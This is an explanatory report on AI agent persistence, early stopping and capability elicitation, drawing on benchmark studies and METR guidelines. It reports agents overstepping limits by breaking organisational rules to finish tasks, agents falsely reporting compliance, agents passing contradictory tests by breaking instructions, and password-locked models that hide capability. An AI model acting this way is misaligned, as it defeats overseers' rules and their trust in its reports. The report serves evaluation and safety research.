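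Agents may both stop too early and continue too long on impossible tasks because they stop when they have something that looks like a result. On AutoLab, any working version of the program looks like a result, even if it is far slower than it could be. On an impossible task, an agent may never produce anything that looks finished, so it keeps trying. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Whatever the cause, a general increase in persistence will make an agent with both problems stop too early less often but continue too long on impossible tasks more often.

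A more specific remedy is to add a separate planning step. Cheng and colleagues had one model plan and another carry out the plan, and the best pair wrongly continued on only 2.6% of the impossible tasks. GPT-5.5 also improved as the planner, with rates of 12.6% to 17.5% depending on its partner. They suggest that listing the required abilities before acting exposes missing tools earlier.

An agent may notice that a task is impossible and still keep going. Chen and colleagues, at Salesforce, tested GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks with a hidden or visible obstacle. They required it to stop, give the correct reason and not invent a result. It identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the tasks, but also met all three requirements in only 40.6%.

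The same study shows that changes meant to make an agent stop correctly can reduce the number of feasible tasks it solves. The researchers had a program search for such changes to the harness and tested the result on new customer service tasks. The agent still stopped correctly on 25% of impossible tasks, but the share of feasible tasks it solved fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. With the changes from a second search, which also rewarded solving feasible tasks, the agent still solved 59.4% of them. Each figure comes from one run on each of 32 tasks, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 19 solved tasks to 9 is large.

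### Breaking rules to finish

Persistence can also lead an agent to do something forbidden. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues at NAVER AI Lab, November 2026) measures this in 12 open models, using 97 scenarios set in simulated organisations. In each scenario, a user assigns an ordinary piece of work and leaves. The agent can complete all of it only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift. For example, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. The correct response is to do the permitted part, stop and report.

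Each scenario had three versions. In the first, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In the second, the user stated the same rule in the instruction. The third had no rule, to check whether an agent that followed the rule in the other versions was too cautious or unable to do the work.

For the versions with a rule, the researchers ran the agent both with and without persistence. Persistence meant instructions at the start to complete the task and up to six re-prompts, each marked as an automatic message that didn't come from the user. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule, first without persistence and then with it. The last column gives the share in which it took the same action when no rule forbade it.

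| Model | Rule in a document | Rule stated by the user | Acted when there was no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% → 89.7% | 12.9% → 15.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% → 80.9% | 1.5% → 12.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% → 14.4% | 0.5% → 1.5% | 91.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% → 1.0% | 0% → 0% | 94.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 32.2% → 43.6% | 4.7% → 8.5% | 88.0% |

The models fall into two groups that the averages don't show. Without persistence, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. GLM 5.3 almost never broke a rule and was also the most likely to act when it was allowed to, so an agent can follow the rules without being reluctant to act. But gpt-oss-20b took the permitted action in only 63.9% of the runs without a rule, so some of its apparent compliance was a failure to do the work.

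In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. A judge model examined a sample of such cases and found that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 89% of them. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule. A reminder to read the documentation would therefore have prevented few of these violations.

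Re-prompts account for at most half of the increase. Among the pairs of runs in which the agent broke the rule only under persistence, half of the violations came before the first re-prompt, when the agent had seen only the completion instructions. Re-prompts that contained the automatic marker but no request to continue made a significant difference in only one of 24 comparisons. So the added violations probably came from the instruction to finish, and the extra turns alone had little effect.

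Persistence was also expensive. The median run went from 22 tool calls to 41, and from 255,000 input tokens to 934,000.

Agents' final reports are a poor way to find such violations. The judge model examined 178 violations, of which the agent disclosed 67 and falsely reported compliance in 60. The researchers chose the sample to cover all the models rather than in proportion to how often each one broke rules, so these shares aren't estimates for agents in general. But they are a good reason to check tool logs and the state of the data, as Lee and colleagues did in their scoring.

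### Questioning users and written reasons

The same team's second paper, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, also November 2026), adds a user who replies during the run. In each of its three tasks, the instruction conflicted with a documented rule. In one, the agent was told to free an amount of storage that it could reach only by deleting records under a legal hold. The team tested three open models and one commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Persistence doubled the violation rate across the four models, from 29.2% to 58.3%.

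They then kept persistence on and varied the scripted user, who spoke whenever the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop.

| Condition | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no added persistence | 38.9% | 0% |
| No user, with persistence | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| User gives no response | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| User briefly agrees | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| User expresses trust and delegates | 65.3% | 6.2% |
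| User asks whether the agent is confident, and why | 41.7% | 2.1% |

With the questioning user, the violation rate fell almost to its level without persistence, even though that user never mentioned rules or safety. When the user expressed trust, the open models committed almost as many violations as when they were left alone. Comparing the four users with each other is cleaner than comparing them with no user, because every run with a user also held the agent's first change for approval. That step didn't block violations, but it may have affected the agent.

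Telling the agent to write down its reasons had part of the same effect. The agent had to keep a file noting what it was doing, why, and which file, result or instruction each decision relied on. With no user present, this lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% with a questioning user. These figures come from three of the four models, including the commercial one. The instruction had no effect on the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, which wrote the file every time but broke the rule in 54.2% of runs with or without the instruction.

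The persistence that raised violations also improved honest work. Lee and colleagues ran the three open models on ten optimisation problems from OPT-BENCH, which are hard to solve perfectly but allow gradual improvement. Persistence raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9% and the average number of tool calls from 12.8 to 32.5. They attribute the gain to more checking rather than better search.

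The average quality of the best solution, where higher is better, was 0.628 without the added persistence. The completion sentence raised it to 0.650, and six re-prompts raised it further to 0.780. Most of the gain came from the re-prompts, and it had levelled off by the fourth. Runs with the questioning user scored 76.5 out of 100 and those with the other three users averaged 76.0, so asking questions didn't reduce quality.

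Both papers measured violation rates on tasks built so that the agent can't fully succeed within the rules, so the rates don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. Real users would also vary their questions and sometimes notice a problem themselves. The only commercial model broke rules in 13 of 48 runs under persistence (27.1%), and 11 of those 13 were on the storage task, so the rate is weak evidence about other tasks or other commercial models. Both papers added persistence through prompts and re-prompts, and a model trained to persist might behave differently. Lee and colleagues link the problem to two OpenAI incidents in 2026, in which persistent agents went beyond their limits while pursuing goals they couldn't reach within the rules.

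### Limits for persistent agents

The harness should cap the number of re-prompts. On the OPT-BENCH problems, a cap of four would have kept nearly all of the gain. For other tasks, a developer can plot the best result after each re-prompt and set the cap where the curve flattens. The harness should also enforce the limit on tokens or money, and any increase should require a person's approval or follow a rule fixed in advance. A cap doesn't prevent violations before the first re-prompt, so it can't be the only safeguard.

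An agent also needs an accepted way to report that a task is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written specification and told them to follow the specification, so they could pass only by breaking that instruction. When agents were allowed to end the run by flagging the task for a person, the pass rate on these tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. These are older models, but the change is easy to test on a new one.

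Telling agents when they must quit improves safety more than telling them only that they may. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with simulated tools, and another model scored safety from 0 to 3. Telling agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Listing the situations in which they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

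But their list was broad, and included any case where the agent could not rule out negative consequences. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of the tasks under it. That may suit tasks chosen for their risks, but the same rule could stop an agent from doing ordinary work. A narrower instruction asks for evidence:

> If you cannot complete the task within these limits, finish every part you can. Then end the run with the status "not possible". Name the obstacle, give the evidence for it, and say what you tried and what would remove the obstacle. A correct report of this kind is an acceptable result.

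The harness must then end the run on this status instead of re-prompting the agent. To keep agents from using the status to avoid difficult work, a person or a separate checker can verify the stated obstacle before accepting the report.

The task instruction should state the limits on the agent's authority, even if a document already contains them. With persistence on, agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke rules stated by the user about a fifth as often as they broke the same rules in a document. The developer can copy the few rules that matter for the task into the instruction and list the approvals the agent doesn't have. One model still broke 23% of the rules that the user had stated, so for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, the tool itself should refuse to act without the required approval.

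Finally, a test of a persistent agent should include control tasks where stopping is correct. As *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains, a reported success on a task with no valid solution must come from an unintended shortcut. But control tasks made from public benchmarks need care. Cheng and colleagues found that agents sometimes gave the right answer without the tools they needed, possibly because they had memorised it in training.

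Each control should have a solvable counterpart, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. The table gives invented results for three harnesses on 100 solvable tasks and 100 tasks that the agent can't complete within the rules.

| | Default | Persistent | Persistent with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable: completed | 40 | 55 | 53 |
| Solvable: wrongly reported as not possible | 8 | 2 | 4 |
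| Impossible: stopped correctly | 70 | 45 | 80 |
| Impossible: broke a rule or falsely reported success | 20 | 45 | 10 |

In the remaining runs, the agent failed in another way or reached a cap. The persistent harness without limits completes two more tasks than the harness with limits, but it also produces 35 more runs in which the agent breaks a rule or falsely reports success. An evaluator who looked only at completed tasks would choose the harness without limits.

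## Judging whether a low score shows a lack of ability

An agent that completes 40% of its tasks may be unable to do the rest, or it may have stopped on some that it could have finished. Evaluators can easily mistake a limit of the test for a limit of the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra made this mistake when the research group Epoch AI had it run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the models' token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

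Evaluators can mistake an early stop for a lack of ability. *Elicitation* is changing the prompts, tools, harness or training to get a model to show the ability it has. *Headroom* is the difference between a model's first score and its score after better elicitation. A low score is good evidence of a lack of ability only if little headroom remains, and evaluators can find out how much remains only by trying to raise the score.

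### METR's three classes of failure

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after moderate elicitation, without the evaluator doing all of it. The evaluator elicits the model on development tasks, runs it on a separate test set, and sorts the failures into three classes.

| Class | Criteria | Examples that involve stopping | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
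| Spurious | Unrelated to underlying ability, easy to correct, and the correction works on nearly all other tasks | Giving up or doing an easier version with plenty of budget left; waiting for confirmation; submitting unchecked work | Correct the fault and rerun, correct it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious correction, and no clear sign that the model could easily learn the skill | Forgetting the goal; judging probabilities badly | Leave the failure in the score after a serious attempt to correct it on the development tasks |
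| Trade-off | Easy to correct for one kind of task, but the correction may cause problems on others | Abandoning an approach too easily; continuing too long with an unpromising one | Treat as spurious, or correct it on the development tasks and leave what remains |

METR classifies giving up with budget left separately from abandoning an approach too easily. An agent gains nothing by giving up on the whole task if the test scores only the result, so telling it to continue should seldom hurt its score. Telling an agent to persist with a particular approach helps if the approach is sound, but otherwise wastes the budget.

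METR adds three signs that a habit is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it accurately, and it recurs mostly in the same direction. A request for confirmation in an unattended run clearly shows all three. A false claim that a program can't run any faster may lack the first, because it might take an expert to see how to speed the program up.

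METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation following them, or tested whether the classes of failure were natural groups that behave as described. METR's *Resources*, the overview published with the guidelines, acknowledges that misclassifying failures can make the estimate too low or too high.

Later work supports some of the scheme. Context anxiety largely disappeared between two Claude models, as one would expect of a failure that is easy to train away, although the models differed in many other respects. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, requiring evidence of completion eliminated premature stops even on kinds of fault that were new to the system, so the correction carried over to other tasks. But on those faults, the number of runs that ended with completion supported by evidence rose only from 30 to 31 of 36. A failure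 can therefore be spurious by METR's criteria and still account for very little of a low score.

The evidence gives less support to METR's classification of giving up. When Lee and colleagues added persistence, agents did better on honest optimisation problems but also broke more rules. A general instruction to persist therefore does not work on "nearly all other tasks", so by METR's own criteria giving up looks more like a trade-off than a fault. A narrower correction, such as telling the agent that nobody will reply, is more likely to work across tasks. Whether giving up is a fault or a trade-off matters less to an evaluator who wants to know what a criminal could get a model to do, since the criminal may not mind if the model breaks rules.

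Counting spurious failures as successes would raise the score from 40% to 75% in the 200-run example under "Recording how runs end". That figure may be useful as a cautious upper bound, but it is far too high as an estimate of ability.

### The case for default behaviour

If a model solves a task after a general instruction that gives no help with the task, it already had the ability, whatever its earlier score was. This is the best argument that early stops hide ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because the agent might succeed under conditions that nobody has tried.

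Small changes have also produced large gains. On PaperBench, o1's score nearly doubled in a harness with no tool for ending the run. In Fulcrum's experiment, a short text about how high the scores could go tripled GPT-5.5's result. Agents on SWE-Bench Pro gained 12.7 points between their first submission and their best one.

Repeated runs also show that one poor run can understate a model's ability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models three times on each of AutoLab's 36 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores of the strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237, but the gap was only 0.122 when counting each model's best run on every task. Weaker models could often reach a competitive solution but did so less reliably. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code performed more consistently in the harnesses built for them than in a shared one, though their best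 scores did not change materially.

Best-of-three scores favour erratic models, which have more lucky runs. This matters less on AutoLab than on a multiple-choice test, because an agent can't write a fast, correct program by guessing.

The other gains are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Fulcrum's text and o1's new harness each changed more than the agent's willingness to continue. All of o1's gain came from writing code, so its default behaviour had apparently hidden only its coding ability.

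### The case for a lack of ability

The opposing view is that stopping at the right time is itself a skill. The agent has to know whether its work is finished, find the next step worth taking and judge whether that step is likely to succeed. Telling it to keep going doesn't give it these abilities. *Agent in a Bottle* similarly calls managing a token budget "itself a capability" that some agents lack. In that study, two solutions that agents delivered without running out of budget scored 0.194 and 0.113 on a task where Claude Sonnet 5, working directly, scored 0.444.

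Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model calls and further credits for computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both.

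Both runs ended with less than half of the money for model calls spent, although the agents could monitor their spending and were encouraged to use the rest. More budget, or another message that the work was unfinished, would probably not have rescued either paper, even though the log alone looks like ordinary early stopping. The agents had submitted their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and their own review process never recommended acceptance, so they had ample notice that the work fell short. They had dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, and they responded to the reviews by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction.

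A repeat on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, Codex, produced nearly all of the same faults, so the first harness probably didn't cause them. But the study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also didn't try handing the project to a fresh agent, the change that helped most in Fulcrum's experiment.

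In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the published method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's didn't improve performance at all. Both agents reran nearly identical training jobs to benefit from random variation, so the amount of computing they used would have overstated their persistence.

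Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the published method in training, tried to build it and gave up after several negative experiments. Because the method is known to work, giving up was a mistake, and it fits METR's example of abandoning an approach too easily. But several negative results are normally a good reason to drop an idea. To continue sensibly, Fable 5.1 would have had to suspect that its implementation was faulty, which takes more than persistence. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper, so finding the idea was not the only obstacle.

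Epoch AI's work tasks raise the same question. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Relying on a first attempt could be a habit that asking for a second would break. The preference for their own work suggests a deeper problem, because an agent that thinks its first version is the best available has no reason to try again.

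Plateaus, like those of o1 on PaperBench and of Fulcrum's re-prompted agents, are the other main evidence that low scores show a lack of ability. But on Fulcrum's tasks, new agents running the same model got further when they took over the earlier results, so the run's history or the harness caused that plateau, not the model. An evaluator should treat a plateau as a limit of ability only if agents in at least one quite different harness also reach it.

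### Habits that prompts cannot change

Early stopping that persists through every change of prompt and harness does not necessarily show a lack of ability, because training may have made the habit so strong that only more training removes it. Under METR's criteria, such a fault counts as spurious if a small amount of training data can correct it. The filtered training by Igbinedion and colleagues may be an example, since it greatly reduced a small model's complaints about length but hardly raised its score.

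*BAGEN* also describes the signal an agent uses to decide when to stop as trainable, and distinguishes two kinds of error with different remedies. Recognising too late that a run will fail is an error of calibration, whereas persistently underestimating how much more budget the run will need is an error of reasoning. METR's criteria would suggest a different classification, because METR treats an error that always goes in one direction as easier to correct than one that goes both ways, and the models in *BAGEN* mostly underestimated the budget they needed. Nobody has settled which classification better predicts what training can fix.

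If a model scores higher after extensive training, it may have learned a new ability during the training, so the improvement is poor evidence that it had the ability before. An evaluator could reduce this risk by training one copy of the model on easy, unrelated tasks in which the agent works to the end, such as making the same small edit in 200 files. A second copy would train on the same tasks, but with examples in which the agent stops partway and hands the work back to the user. If the first copy then does better on hard research tasks than both the original model and the second copy, it has probably lost a habit of stopping, since it learned nothing about research.

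METR suggests checking the evaluation itself with a *password-locked* model, which developers have trained to act less capable unless its prompt contains a certain password. Here, they could train the model to quit after using a fifth of its budget. An evaluator who doesn't know the password then applies the usual elicitation and compares the result with the unlocked score. If the locked model still scores much lower, the same procedure could miss a natural habit of quitting.

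### A procedure for deciding

The evaluator can narrow down the explanation in this order:

1. Remove faults of the test. Check that each task is solvable with the permitted tools, fix crashes and missing signals, and raise the token cap until few runs reach it.
2. Read the failed runs on the development tasks, and look for habits that an attentive non-expert could correct.
3. Change one thing at a time on those tasks. Keep the changes that help without revealing anything about the solution.
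4. Run the test set in at least two different harnesses, with several attempts per task.
5. Resume a random sample of the failed runs that the agent ended, and compare them with fresh attempts.
6. Where resumed runs still fail, supply one missing judgement at a time.

#### Resuming the runs

The 200 runs from the earlier example can illustrate the fifth step. The evaluator draws 40 of the 70 failed runs that the agent ended itself, restores their files and history, and tells the agent to continue with a fixed number of extra tokens. Ten succeed. But the agent would have solved some tasks on any further try, so the evaluator also makes 40 fresh attempts at the same tasks, each with the same number of extra tokens, and four succeed.

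| | Successes | Expected among all 70 | Share of 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed runs | 10 of 40 | 17.5 | 8.75 points |
| Fresh attempts | 4 of 40 | 7 | 3.5 points |
| Difference | 6 of 40 | 10.5 | 5.25 points |

Resuming every such run would raise the score from 40% to 48.75%, well below the ceiling of 75%. This gain of 8.75 points is 5.25 points more than another try would have added.

Forty runs per group is a small sample. The success rates are 25% and 10%, and the standard error of their difference is

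√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 40) ≈ 8.3 points.

A rough 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from −1 to 31 points. The evaluator should call this result suggestive and test more tasks before relying on it.

The comparison also favours resumption, because a fresh attempt uses some of its tokens to repeat the early work. It can help to add a third group, in which a new agent receives the old files but not the old conversation. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for coding agents. When a monitor predicts failure, the harness starts a new attempt without the earlier history and offers the previous edits as an optional, unverified patch. Treating the patch as unverified is sensible, since inherited work can mislead. In the study by Li and colleagues, experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score by 0.093 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's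 by 0.017.

The evaluator should also resume a sample of successful runs with the same message, so that the message doesn't reveal the grade and the evaluator can count correct answers that the agent spoils after resuming. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues showing that coding agents can lose a correct fix through later edits. If 2 of 40 resumed successes went wrong, the evaluator would expect 4 losses among all 80 successes. Those losses would lower the score by 2 points, leaving a net gain of 6.75 points for a user.

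How the groups compare suggests what to do next.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Resumed runs clearly do better than fresh attempts | The agent stopped with useful work left | Change the instruction or the harness and repeat the test |
| Both do about equally well | Results vary from run to run | Report average and best scores over several attempts |
| A new agent with the old files does best | The history of the run held the agent back | Use handoffs or more compaction |
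| Resumed agents stop again at once | Unclear | Try another harness or a little training |
| Resumed agents work on but don't succeed | Probably a missing skill | Find out which one with hints |

#### Giving hints

An evaluator can use hints to test separately the skills that the ability argument depends on. The evaluator first gives the agent a list of the requirements still open. If the agent then succeeds, it could do the work but hadn't noticed that it was unfinished. If it fails, the evaluator adds the next useful step. Vasudevan and colleagues went further and gave their agents complete routes. The large gain suggests that the agents could carry out the work but had trouble finding the route themselves.

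A success after a hint does not show that the agent could have done the task alone, so it should not count towards the score. If an agent fails even after the method has been fully explained, as Fable 5 did, this suggests a problem with carrying out the work.

The recorded runs can show differences that scores leave out. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the earliest to stop on AutoLab in the analysis by Zheng and colleagues. They also had similar average scores in the study by Li and colleagues, at 0.663 and 0.652. But GPT-5.5 was better at turning its ideas into working programs, while Gemini was better at keeping its best version and recovering from setbacks, so the same instruction to continue could help one more than the other.

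### Gaps between harnesses

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) tested whether strong models do well in any reasonable harness, which would make this work less necessary as models improve. (Jason Starace is an independent researcher, not the Starace who led the PaperBench study.) GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants. Its questions require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models attempted its two easier levels in three harnesses: a simple loop; a team of planner, actor and rater; and a design that plans first and then carries out the plan. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses.

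| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The gap shrinks from the weakest Claude model to the strongest on the easier questions, as Starace had predicted, but not on the harder ones. There, Opus 4.7 has the largest gap in the study, scoring 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the team. Starace concludes that the gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

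The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The table leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault in Anthropic's service, and if those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus 4.7 on level 2 is 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two harnesses, so the way each harness organises the work may not explain the whole gap. All models ran with reasoning switched off, though most people would use it for hard questions.

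The gap doesn't measure early stopping either. On level 2, agents in the simple loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 for the team and 6 for the design that plans first. They usually achieved less despite the extra work. The study is a good reason to test a second harness even for a very capable model, but an evaluator who finds a large gap still has to check how the runs ended before blaming low persistence.

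### What a report should disclose

A reader can judge a low score only by knowing how hard the evaluator tried to raise it. An evaluation report should state:

- the model version, effort setting, harness, tools and full instructions, including anything about persistence
- the token cap, the way of counting tokens, and what the agent knew about its budget
- how many runs succeeded, and how many failures ended by the agent's choice, at a cap or in a crash
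- the number of attempts per task, with average and best scores kept apart
- every change tried on the development tasks, including those that didn't help
- the results of resumed runs and their controls
- the score before and after any correction of spurious failures.

The last item is meant to keep the score from depending on the evaluator's judgement. METR would have evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best score and describe why it failed, so that a third party can check the classification. If the score drops noticeably after the evaluator has excluded or repeated runs, METR treats the drop as a warning sign of manipulation.

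METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance, and that any safety margin they add is large enough. Evaluators do not have to prove that no such way exists, since another team might try a hundred ideas and find one that works. METR recommends testing the declaration later by having another team try to beat the score.

METR still follows part of this scheme. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a harness and corrects spurious failures on a small development set, then runs each task in the test set six times. Afterwards it checks whether the model cheated and whether the model had enough tokens.

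### Using a low score as an upper limit

A score by itself is a lower limit on a model's ability, because it shows what the model did at least once under the test conditions. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper limit, and may be tempted to treat a low score as evidence of one.

In the 200-run example, the 75% ceiling doesn't count the 45 runs that failed at the token cap or the 5 that crashed, but the agent might have succeeded in those too. Counting them raises the ceiling to 100%, which rules out nothing. The evaluator has to raise the cap and repeat the crashed runs before using the failures to set any limit on the agent's success rate.

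Repeated failure on one task is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent fails in all six runs, a success rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. With 20 failures in a row, the figure falls to about 14%. This calculation assumes independent runs under fixed conditions. If all 20 end because the agent waits for a confirmation, they show only how reliably it waits.

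A low score may therefore serve as a provisional upper limit on a model's ability if the agent had an ample budget, resuming its run and trying a second harness raised the score little, the elicitation method could recover an ability from a model trained to hide it, and the limit includes a margin for future improvements. Even then, the limit applies only to the tested version and the kind of access that the test imitated. If the developer publishes the model's weights, others can train away its habit of stopping, so the evaluator has to include such training in the test or leave a larger margin.
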